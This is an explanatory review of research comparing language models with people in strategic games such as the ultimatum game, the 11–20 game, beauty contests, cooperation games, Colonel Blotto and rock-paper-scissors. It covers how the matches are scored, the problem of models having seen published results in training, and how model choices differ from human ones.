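# How well language models predict human strategic and deceptive behavior

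## What it means to predict human strategy

Language models are computer systems trained to continue text. Since 2022, researchers in economics, psychology and political science have used them in place of people in experiments on strategic behavior, where the best choice depends on what somebody else will do. The researchers then compare the models' choices with what people did.

One of the earliest tests used the ultimatum game. A proposer receives $10 and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low ones. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, replaced the responder with a model. They wrote a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner offers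 Ms. Huang $4, ended the text just before her decision, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer with 10,000 pairs of names. With the largest of the five OpenAI models they tried on this game, the simulated responders almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much like the people in earlier experiments. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

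The names also affected acceptance rates, though this result is harder to interpret. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. Human experiments have found inconsistent gender differences in this game. We can't tell from the simulation alone whether such a large gap reflects how people behave or only how the model does.

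Two other groups began working on the same idea at about the same time. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 the backgrounds of thousands of real respondents to American political surveys and had it answer as each of them, producing what they called a "silicon sample". Human judges thought that people had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists of words about the two parties, compared with 61.7 percent of the lists people had actually written. The study simulated opinions rather than moves in a game, and Aher and colleagues thought that experiments might be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict their survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) applied the idea to economics by giving a model money, information and preferences and observing its choices.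 A common name for a simulated person of this kind is a "synthetic participant".

Researchers simulate people with language models mostly for practical reasons. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in software for such simulations, ran all their experiments in minutes for very little money, and they recommend simulation mainly as a pilot for studies with people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) argues for simulation because researchers can generate far more simulated participants than they could recruit. Some experiments are also unethical to run on people, such as Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter ordered subjects to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Another reason is that companies now use models to negotiate and deal with customers, so it matters where the models' behavior differs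 from what people expect of each other.

### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game is a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

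A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose randomly, playing each move with probability one third. If a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, every move against such an opponent earns two thirds of a point on average, so neither player gains by switching. People don't play this way. For example, they favor rock on the first move and react to the previous round in patterned ways.

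Level-k reasoning describes how many steps ahead a player thinks about others. The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and if they pick at random, their numbers average about 50. A level-1 player expects that and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and picks 22, and so on down to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. But a player who picks 0 will usually lose to people who reason only one or two steps.

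Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the classic test, the false-belief task. A child watches somebody put an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and then has to say where the person will look for it. A child with a theory of mind points to the old place.

Deception is speech or action chosen to give another player a false belief. It requires some theory of mind, because the deceiver has to plan for a belief they do not share. A lie is deception by a statement the speaker thinks is false, as when a card player with a pair of twos claims to have three aces. A bluff is an action that signals a stronger position or a firmer intention than the player has, such as raising the bet with the same pair of twos.

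### Four abilities

These terms distinguish four abilities that studies often treat as one. A system plays well if it earns high payoffs. It simulates a human group if its choices, over many runs, are distributed like the group's. It predicts a person if it assigns high probability to her next action, given what she has done so far. It deceives a person if it chooses words or moves to give her a false belief and she ends up holding that belief.

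Being able to predict people's moves, play well or deceive opponents does not guarantee being able to do the other two. A program that picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability plays the Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it, but it is useless for predicting anybody's next move. Conversely, a table could accurately predict how often poker players bluff without ever fooling an opponent.

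Real models also show such gaps. Aher and colleagues asked models to simulate ordinary people guessing obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees. This fails as a simulation of a crowd, because most ordinary people wouldn't know the answer.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, with one answer per request. It answered A in all 200 requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30. The researchers found a similar gap with real opinion surveys. When they simulated a population one persona at a time, they would have had to change 46 percent of the answers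 to match the human results, compared with 22 percent when they asked the model directly for the distribution of answers. Whether a model appears able to simulate a group therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks.

### Scoring a match

The measures that researchers use reward different things. Suppose half the people in an experiment choose 0 and half choose 10. The average is 5, and a model that always answers 5 matches it perfectly while matching no person. Here is how that model compares with two others, one that always answers 0 and one that picks 0 or 10 by a coin flip:

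| Answers | Average (people: 5) | Distance from the human distribution | Individual choices guessed exactly | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 0 or 10 by coin flip | 5 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

The third column is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's answers would have to move, on average, to turn their distribution into the human one. It measures distributional match, the agreement in the whole spread of choices, and only the coin flip matches the human distribution. The last column doesn't distinguish the three. This is why Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, advise researchers to run a model many times and compare full distributions, not averages.

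Some measures give a model a higher score for being too typical. One kind of "Turing test" scores an answer by how probable it is among human answers. If 60 percent of people cooperate in a game and 40 percent don't, a model that always cooperates scores 0.60, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, on average. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses a comparison by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which, averaged across games, a random model answer was more probable under the human distribution than a random human answer. Such uniform answers are a serious flaw in a model meant to represent a population, but less so in one meant to represent a single person.

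The simplest measure of how well a particular person's choices are predicted is accuracy, the share of choices guessed correctly, but it ignores how confident the guesses were. Log-likelihood includes confidence. It is the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the person's actual choice, usually averaged over choices, and values closer to zero are better. When there are three options, random guessing gives each a probability of 1/3 and scores ln(1/3), about −1.10 per choice. A prediction that gave the actual choice a probability of 1/2 scores about −0.69.

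Accuracy and log-likelihood can rank forecasts differently. For example, suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and a forecast gives rock a probability of 0.9 and paper and scissors 0.05 each in every round. The forecast's accuracy is 50 percent, which is better than chance. Its average log-likelihood is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.05)/2, or about −1.55, which is worse than random guessing because it gave a probability of only 0.05 to the move played in half the rounds.

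*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) scored 20 models separately on several of these abilities, using records from an online platform for economic games. The table shows five of the models. The first two columns are scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and the third is the share of beauty contest sessions the model won against recorded human players.

| Model | Distance from the human distribution, first-round choices | Average error on a person's next move | Beauty contests won |
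|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 18.1 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 19.4 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 14% |
| Centaur | 16.9 | 23.3 | 4% |

Among these five models, the ranking for predicting an individual is nearly the reverse of the ranking for simulating a group. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had the lowest next-move error of all 20 models but one of the poorer distributional matches. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern and hardly ever won. The win rates are useful only for comparing models, because the chance of winning a beauty contest depends on group size. Huang and colleagues calculated a baseline for the distances by resampling the human choices and comparing them with the originals. That distance was 2.0, much smaller than the distances for even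 the better simulations in the table.

### Why a study needs people in it

All of these scores require data from people who did the same task as the models. Wang and colleagues had good data of this kind, from an existing dataset in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 kinds of computer opponent. The researchers had their models play the same games with the same payoffs and nearly the same instructions.

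Many studies don't collect their own human data for comparison. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies of models in strategic games. Two had no human comparison group, and nine took their human figures from older publications. These counts are rough because Teo worked largely from abstracts. Older figures are better than none, but the people in those studies may have played for different stakes, with different wording, or in another country or decade. The effects of any of these can be mistaken for a difference between people and models. The ultimatum game results of Aher and colleagues also rely on human figures from earlier publications.

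Matching a proper human comparison group in one game doesn't show that a model will match people in another. *General Social Agents* (2025) illustrates this with a dictator game, in which one player divides $20 and the other has no say. The human choices are 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. A model told "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" fits these better than a model with no instruction, even if the researcher tunes the prompt on half the data and tests it on the other half. But the prompt contains nothing about why people give what they do, so there is no reason to trust it in a different game.

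Models may also have seen the answers in training. Their training text includes textbooks and published papers that give the rules, the equilibria and often the human results of famous games. A model can therefore appear to predict people when it is only repeating a published result. Gao and colleagues asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to write out the instructions for the beauty contest game, 100 times each. The models got them right 75 to 100 percent of the time. For the 11–20 game, a less famous test of level-k reasoning, the rate was close to zero, and the models' choices in that game did not match people's.

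Tests of theory of mind have the same weakness. Keller and Eisenmann recount that GPT-4 reached human level on published false-belief tasks, which were probably in its training data. On new tests that other researchers wrote, it scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

Models do not always match human choices in studies they saw during training, though. Horton and colleagues ran four models, including GPT-4o, on dictator games from a well-known 2002 paper that was almost certainly in the training data. Without a persona in the prompt, the models chose quite differently from the people in that paper. If a model can recite a game, that is a reason to distrust a good score on it, but it does not prove that the score came from memory.

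The usual remedy is to write new material, as Aher and colleagues did for all of their four experiments except the ultimatum game. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set a stricter condition, "no training leakage", which requires that the test data and the training data do not overlap. A researcher can meet it by taking a model with fixed, published weights and testing it only on material that appeared after its training ended. Few researchers have done this. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects, only one of which checked a model's predictions against people in new scenarios.

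## One-shot games compared with human choices

The 11–20 game is a good first example because Gao and colleagues found that hardly any model could recite its rules. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed it in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* so that a single choice would show how many steps ahead a player had reasoned. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

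A player who doesn't think about the other player will ask for 20, the level-0 choice. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

### The equilibrium of the 11–20 game

No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium. If both players asked for 18, for example, either would gain by asking for 17 instead. In equilibrium, the players therefore have to randomize, and only among requests that earn the same on average.

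A request for 20 always earns 20, since nobody can ask for 21. A request for 19 earns 19, plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20. The two are equally good if that probability is 1/20. More generally, if p(n) is the probability that the other player asks for n, a request for n earns n + 20 × p(n + 1) on average. Setting this equal to 20 gives

p(n + 1) = (20 − n) / 20.

So players ask for 20 with probability 5 percent, 19 with 10 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 17 with 20 percent and 16 with 25 percent, which adds up to 75 percent. The formula would give 15 a probability of 30 percent, but only 25 percent is left, so 15 gets that. A request for 14 would earn 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19 on average, which is less than 20, so nobody makes it.

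Players must sometimes ask for 20, as the derivation assumes. If nobody did, a request for 19 could never earn the bonus, so asking for 20 would be better. Nobody would then ask for 19, and the same argument would rule out 18 and every lower number.

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play the game for money. None had studied game theory. The last column below shows the average amount each request would earn against these students, calculated from their choices.

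| Request | Level | Nash equilibrium | People | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Almost everybody who chose one of these three numbers described level-k reasoning in their written explanation, while those who asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed. The most common request, 17, was also the most profitable against this group.

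### Models in the 11–20 game

In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models, using the same rules. GPT-4's request was 19 every time. Claude 3 Sonnet's was 20 almost every time, but 19 when the researchers repeated the experiment in October. GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's do. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly stayed at levels 0 and 1, about two levels below the typical student.

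The researchers measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with the average of both. As they calculate it, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no choice in common. They then tried many ways to bring the models' choices closer to people's. The table gives the best result for each.

| What the researchers tried | Closest model | Distance from people |
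|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 |
| A request to think step by step | Llama 3 8B | 0.40 |
| The rules in Chinese, Spanish or German | GPT-3.5 (Chinese) | 0.38 |
| A role as a "human" or "rational" player | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| An emotional appeal | Llama 2 7B | 0.21 |
| Advice to take a deep breath first | Llama 3 8B | 0.19 |
| Three worked examples | Llama 3 70B | 0.16 |
| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | GPT-4 | 0.13 |
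| Fine-tuning on many other psychology experiments | Centaur | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the human results of this game | GPT-4o | 0.01 |

By the same measure, the Nash equilibrium is about 0.17 from the students' choices, closer than any of the eight models came when given only the rules.

Fine-tuned GPT-4o was the only model whose choices the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the human ones. But they had trained it on 108 choices distributed exactly as in the original paper, with reasons reconstructed from that paper, and then compared it with the same distribution. This shows that a model can learn a distribution and sample from it, but not whether it would match people in a game it had not seen. The improvement from giving models access to the paper has the same weakness, and models given worked examples mostly chose numbers near those in the examples. Gao and colleagues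 also recruited 143 Americans to play and gave the models their ages, incomes, education and other details, but this did not make the models' choices more varied or more like people's.

Two variants of the game test whether a model reacts to the rules. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the other, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so a player who reasons further and asks for less loses no money. Among Arad and Rubinstein's students, the share choosing 19 rose from 12 percent in the basic game to 47 percent in the first variant and 40 percent in the second. The original figures show a clear shift in the second variant, although Gao and colleagues describe human choices there as not significantly changed. GPT-4 chose 19 in all three versions, so it matched the most common human choice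 in both variants without responding to the change in rules.

Later models produced mixed results. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024, updated 2025), Kader and Lee compared three ordinary models with three reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and collected 100 answers from each. In the 11–20 game, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as many steps ahead as people. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4, often chose 20 or seemed to choose at random, even though both did very well in the beauty contest.

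### Guessing two thirds of the average

The beauty contest has a much longer record of human play, which allowed Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, to test models on 16 versions of it from five earlier papers. They used five models from 2024 and 2025 and asked each for 50 answers per version. The prompt gave the rules, described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and knowledge as they did. For six of the versions, the researchers compared the models' average guesses directly with human averages:

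| Opponents and target | People | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 players, students, 1/2 of average | 27.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 18 players, students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| 18 players, economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| 18 players, conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
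| 2 players, economics students, 2/3 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| 2 players, conference audience, 2/3 | 21.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The models guessed lower than people in 28 of the 30 comparisons, which put them closer to the equilibrium of 0. The researchers call this more sophisticated play, but a lower guess isn't necessarily more likely to win. If students average 36.7, the winning number is two thirds of that, or 24.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed about 22, which would have been close, while Llama 4 Maverick's guess of 2.8 would have been far too low.

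When the rules or the opponents changed, the models' guesses mostly moved in the same direction as people's. People and all five models guessed higher when the target depended on the highest number chosen instead of the average. Claude Sonnet 4's guesses rose from 13.7 to 34.9. People who score well on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether somebody resists an intuitive but wrong answer, guess lower than those who score badly. The models also guessed lower when the prompt placed them in a high-scoring group. Anger raised the guesses of both people and models. Sadness made no clear difference to people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from almost 0 in a neutral group to 13.7 in a sad one.

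Some of these results depended on the prompt's wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the students' two-thirds game rose from 22 to 34, close to the human average of 37. In one pair of games, it also guessed slightly higher in the high-scoring group than in the low-scoring one, the reverse of the human pattern. The other four models followed the human pattern in that pair.

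Guesses also varied with model size. In the same students' game, older Llama models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters guessed 53, 39, 43, 34 and 18 on average. The 3-billion and 70-billion models came within three points of the human average, but this is weak evidence that they predict people well. The smallest model guessed about what a random player would and the largest guessed far below people, so the averages had to pass the human one somewhere in between.

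In the two-player version, the target is two thirds of the average of the two numbers, so it lies below their midpoint and closer to the lower number. The lower guess therefore wins, and a player who picks 0 can't lose, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant choice. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of an academic conference audience chose 0.

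The models also missed that 0 is dominant. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the researchers found no answer that correctly explained why. Llama 4 Maverick's average guess was 0.9 against the conference audience but 18.7 against students, although 0 is the safe choice against both. People make the same mistake, so it arguably counts in the models' favor as simulations and is a failure only if the aim is to play well.

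Kader and Lee found one exception, o1-preview, released in 2024. It played the two-player game almost exactly as a fully rational player would, which also made it a poor stand-in for people. In the standard game with 11 players, they estimated that reasoning models reasoned one or two levels deeper than ordinary ones. But when the target was four thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 67 to 89 and finally to 100, all the models did badly and the ordinary ones seemed to guess at random. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training text mostly covers versions in which the numbers go down.

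*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reached the opposite conclusion. Its models reasoned only at levels 0 to 1, below the human results in earlier publications. They played against one another, while Alekseenko and colleagues gave theirs descriptions of human opponents. Changing either the model or the description of the opponents can shift a guess by 10 points or more, so the finding that models guess lower than people applies only to particular models and prompts.

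The human averages also vary, though less. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a new experiment in which people's suggested guesses averaged 36.6, statistically indistinguishable from the 1995 results in the table. The paper compares this with an earlier experiment in which the average was 43.9. The new result supports the 1995 figure, but a gap of a few points between a model and one group of people could be due to the choice of group.

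### Sharing and cooperating

In games about sharing money, unlike number-guessing games, players may care what the other person gets. Early studies found that models were more generous than people. According to Alekseenko and colleagues, a 2023 study by Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that models preferred fair splits in the dictator game even more than people did. Gao and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models prefer cooperation more strongly than people do.

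Teo sees a consistent pattern across published comparisons, in which models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. But these tendencies differ and are sometimes opposites. In the dictator game, the equilibrium for players who care only about money is to give nothing, so a model can't be both fairer than people and closer to the equilibrium.

The best-known favorable result comes from Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, who compared models with a large database of human play. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their findings. GPT-4's choices passed as human in most of the games. The main exception was the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, who may return some of it. GPT-4 gave more than people typically do and, unlike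 many people, never kept everything. It also cooperated more than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer each time, as one person might if asked repeatedly. This consistency doesn't lower its score in Mei's test, which scores single answers, but it is why a model that always answers 19 scores so badly on Gao's measure.

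Giving simulated players different instructions is one way to make their choices vary. In Horton's dictator game with a version of GPT-3, the model always chose the split with the highest total payoff unless told otherwise. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, matching the human choices took a population of 52 percent selfish, 32 percent efficiency-minded and 15 percent inequality-averse simulated players. Those shares came from the human data, so they describe the people in that experiment and would have to be tested on another experiment to show whether they can predict behavior.

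Cera Palatsi and colleagues found a much closer match without any personas. Their human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In each game, two players chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got S points and the defector got T. The organizers varied S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which makes 121 games. These include a prisoner's dilemma (S = 0, T = 15) and a game in which cooperating is better whatever the other player does (S = 10, T = 5).

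The researchers gave all 121 games to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, three small open models. When they asked Llama for its choice in one word, it cooperated almost at random. They then had it work through the payoffs step by step in writing, used Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic, and extracted the choices from the rest. With this procedure, Llama's cooperation rates across the games correlated at 0.89 with the human rates. It cooperated 40 percent of the time overall, compared with 48 percent for people. Mistral cooperated 72 percent of the time, and Qwen's choices closely followed the Nash equilibrium.

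This is good evidence that a small model can reproduce how people respond to changing payoffs, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce the response rates themselves. The mean squared difference between Llama's rates and the human ones was 0.031, or a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per game. The match appeared for only one of three models, and only with the last of four extraction methods. Without human data, a researcher would not have known to choose Llama over Qwen.

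Cera Palatsi and colleagues addressed part of this problem by simulating new games, with payoffs outside the original range, and preregistering predictions of how people would play. Because the predictions were registered before anyone had played these games, they can't be adjusted to fit the results, and the model can't have memorized those results. The predictions will be evidence for the method if people play the new games and choose as predicted.

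Several differences help explain why this study succeeded where Gao's failed. Players chose between two options instead of ten, so a single cooperation rate describes the whole distribution for each game. The models reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers filtered the answers. Most importantly, the study measured correlation across 121 games, so a model could score well by cooperating more in the games where people cooperate more, even if its rates were too high or too low. The models in the beauty contest would have done fairly well by that standard, since their guesses usually moved in the right direction when the rules changed. Current evidence supports using models to predict the direction of an effect more than its size.

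### Colonel Blotto

All the games so far have few options and simple rules. In a Colonel Blotto game, players divide a limited budget among several contests without knowing how their opponent will divide theirs. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tournaments, held in late 2025 with 222 human entrants. Each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once.

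An even split gives each state 11 trips, with one left over. A player who expects an even split can give up one state and send more trips than the opponent to each of the other eight. A player who expects that strategy can give up two, and so on. The strongest entries tended to concentrate on about five states and send a few trips to the rest, to win any that an opponent had abandoned. The winner of the third tournament sent 2, 22, 3, 14, 22, 17, 15, 4 and 1 trips.

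The first tournament had only human entries. The second also included one entry from each of several popular models, and in the third the researchers matched 207 human entries with 207 from 26 models. People took all top ten places in both the second and third tournaments. In the third, 48 percent of human entries sent more than 11 trips to exactly five states, compared with 19 percent of model entries. The models stayed near the even split four times as often as people, and 43 percent of the models' numbers ended in 1, such as 11 or 21, compared with 19 percent of people's.

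Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperformed models, which is true on average, but the models differed widely. The published scores imply that the average human entry earned about 238 of a possible 413 points, and the average model entry about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the human average. The low model average was largely due to small and older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67. Yet Llama 3.1 8B came closest to people in the Barcelona games, so how well a model matched people in one game was a poor guide to its play in another.

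People barely changed their entries when models joined the tournament. In the beauty contest, however, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people guess lower against models than against other people.

### One choice per person

One-shot experiments can show whether a model's choices are distributed like those of a group under fixed rules, but they show much less about the individuals in the group. If half of all players cooperate, each person may cooperate half the time, or half may always cooperate and half never. A model could match the cooperation rate in either case and still fail to predict what a particular person will do next.

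The Barcelona data show that such differences between people are real. Because visitors played games with different payoffs, the original researchers could sort them by their pattern of choices. About 30 percent seemed to care most about not falling behind the other player, 21 percent guarded against the worst outcome, 20 percent went for the best possible one, 17 percent always cooperated, and 12 percent followed no clear rule. Llama closely matched the average rates, but it could have done so without reproducing this mix. Researchers need several choices from the same person to test whether a model can tell one kind of player from another.

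## Predicting people's next choice in repeated tasks

In a repeated game, a forecaster can use a player's past choices to predict the next one. Wang and colleagues compared people and models in this way, using the rock-paper-scissors data mentioned earlier, which contain 129,087 human choices. In November and December 2025, they had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B) play the same 15 computer opponents. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each opponent, for a total of 90,000 choices per model.

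Seven of the opponents followed a fixed rule in 90 percent of rounds. The simplest went from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, while the most complicated used its own recent moves and the latest result. The other eight tracked patterns in the player's moves and played the move that would beat the one they predicted next. A player who worked out any of these rules could exploit it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, probably because they found the patterns sooner. Given enough rounds, people reached similar win rates against the fixed rules. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed rule. Against the next two most complicated, people and GPT OSS 120B stayed near chance while the three stronger models did better. People also won less often against the two hardest pattern-tracking opponents than they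 would have by playing at random. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect it couldn't use such a long record.

The models had an advantage in this comparison because, before every move, the prompt listed all the earlier rounds and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw each result once and had to remember it, so some of the gap may come from memory rather than strategic skill.

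### Programs that predict each side

To find out how the two sides' choices differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to raise their scores. The search began with a program that gave each move a probability of one third. Gemini 2.5 Flash then proposed changes based on earlier programs and their scores. Each program used the latest moves and points to update a small memory and gave a probability for each possible next move.

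The researchers scored each program on how well it predicted choices and how simple its code was, since long programs are hard to interpret. To measure prediction, they fitted the program's adjustable numbers to some games and tested it on others. They ran the search on half the games and used the other half for the final scores, then picked the simplest program whose final score was within 0.005 of the best. The prediction score is roughly the typical probability that a program assigned to the move a player made, so random guessing scores 0.333. The program they picked for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

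The best evolved programs predicted both people and models better than an established type of formula from behavioral game theory, which the researchers had extended to repeated play. They also did at least as well as a neural network, which is much harder to interpret.

The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro have a similar structure. Both store a value for each move in each situation, where the situation is the pair of moves just played. There are nine such pairs and three moves, so this takes 27 numbers, which the program adjusts according to the points earned. Both also keep track of the opponent, but in different detail:

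| Player | What the program counts about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often it has played each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often each move has followed each other move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move has followed each pair of moves | 27 |

For example, the opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays all three equally often, so the three counts in the human program can't be used to predict its next move. The nine counts in Gemini's program show the cycle after a few rounds. The human program can still learn to beat this opponent through its 27 values, but only by trying out moves in each of the nine situations. This fits with people's slower start and similar win rates later on.

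The programs also differ in what they learn from a round. Gemini's program updates the values of the two moves it didn't play, because the opponent's move shows what they would have earned. The human program updates only the value of the move it played. Neither program allows for an opponent who is trying to predict it, so both are level-1 players.

Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that people or models really choose this way. Most people in the data played only one game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. The human program therefore describes an average player, and an expert might choose quite differently. It predicted people's choices better than the models' programs did, but predicted the models' choices worse. The programs for the three stronger models were almost interchangeable.

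### Older models against simple opponents

Earlier models did worse against opponents of this kind. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock scores 4 points to 0 and any other win scores 3 to 1. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, because a win with rock is worth more and paper beats rock. The human data came from an earlier experiment with the same design.

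When the models played one another, the next move depended significantly on the last result in 63 of 126 runs. The same was true of 36 of 90 people. The researchers then had the models play two simple programs. The table shows the average number of points by which people and models finished ahead of each program.

| The program's rule | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| After a win, repeat; after a loss, switch to the move that beats its last one | +6.3 | +14.6 |
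| After a win, switch to the move its last one beats; after a loss, repeat | +24.7 | −15.6 |

The second program should be easy to beat because it repeats a losing move, so anyone who wins once can keep winning by repeating their own move. People tend to repeat a winning move anyway, which may be why they did so well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, finished 53 points behind on average, and only Claude 3.7 finished ahead. The models' individual averages are all multiples of one third, which suggests that each played about three matches, so their ranking is uncertain. Three of the fixed rules in Wang's study also depended on the previous result, and the newer Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did better than people against two of them.

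Zheng and colleagues also repeated an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the other player got 10. Some games could end at random after any round.

Suppose a player defects against someone who has been cooperating but will defect forever in response. The defector gains 35 points at once (100 instead of 65) and loses 30 in each later round (35 instead of 65). If the chance of another round is always one half, there will be one later round on average, so the defector gains an average of 5 points overall. If the chance is three quarters, there will be three later rounds on average, and the defector loses an average of 55 points overall.

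In the human experiment, people cooperated 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 percent when the chance was one half, and 38 percent when it was three quarters. When people knew the game would last one, two or four rounds, they cooperated 10, 10 and 21 percent of the time, respectively. The models also cooperated more when there might be another round, but Zheng and colleagues found them more rigid than people and less sensitive to changes in the game.

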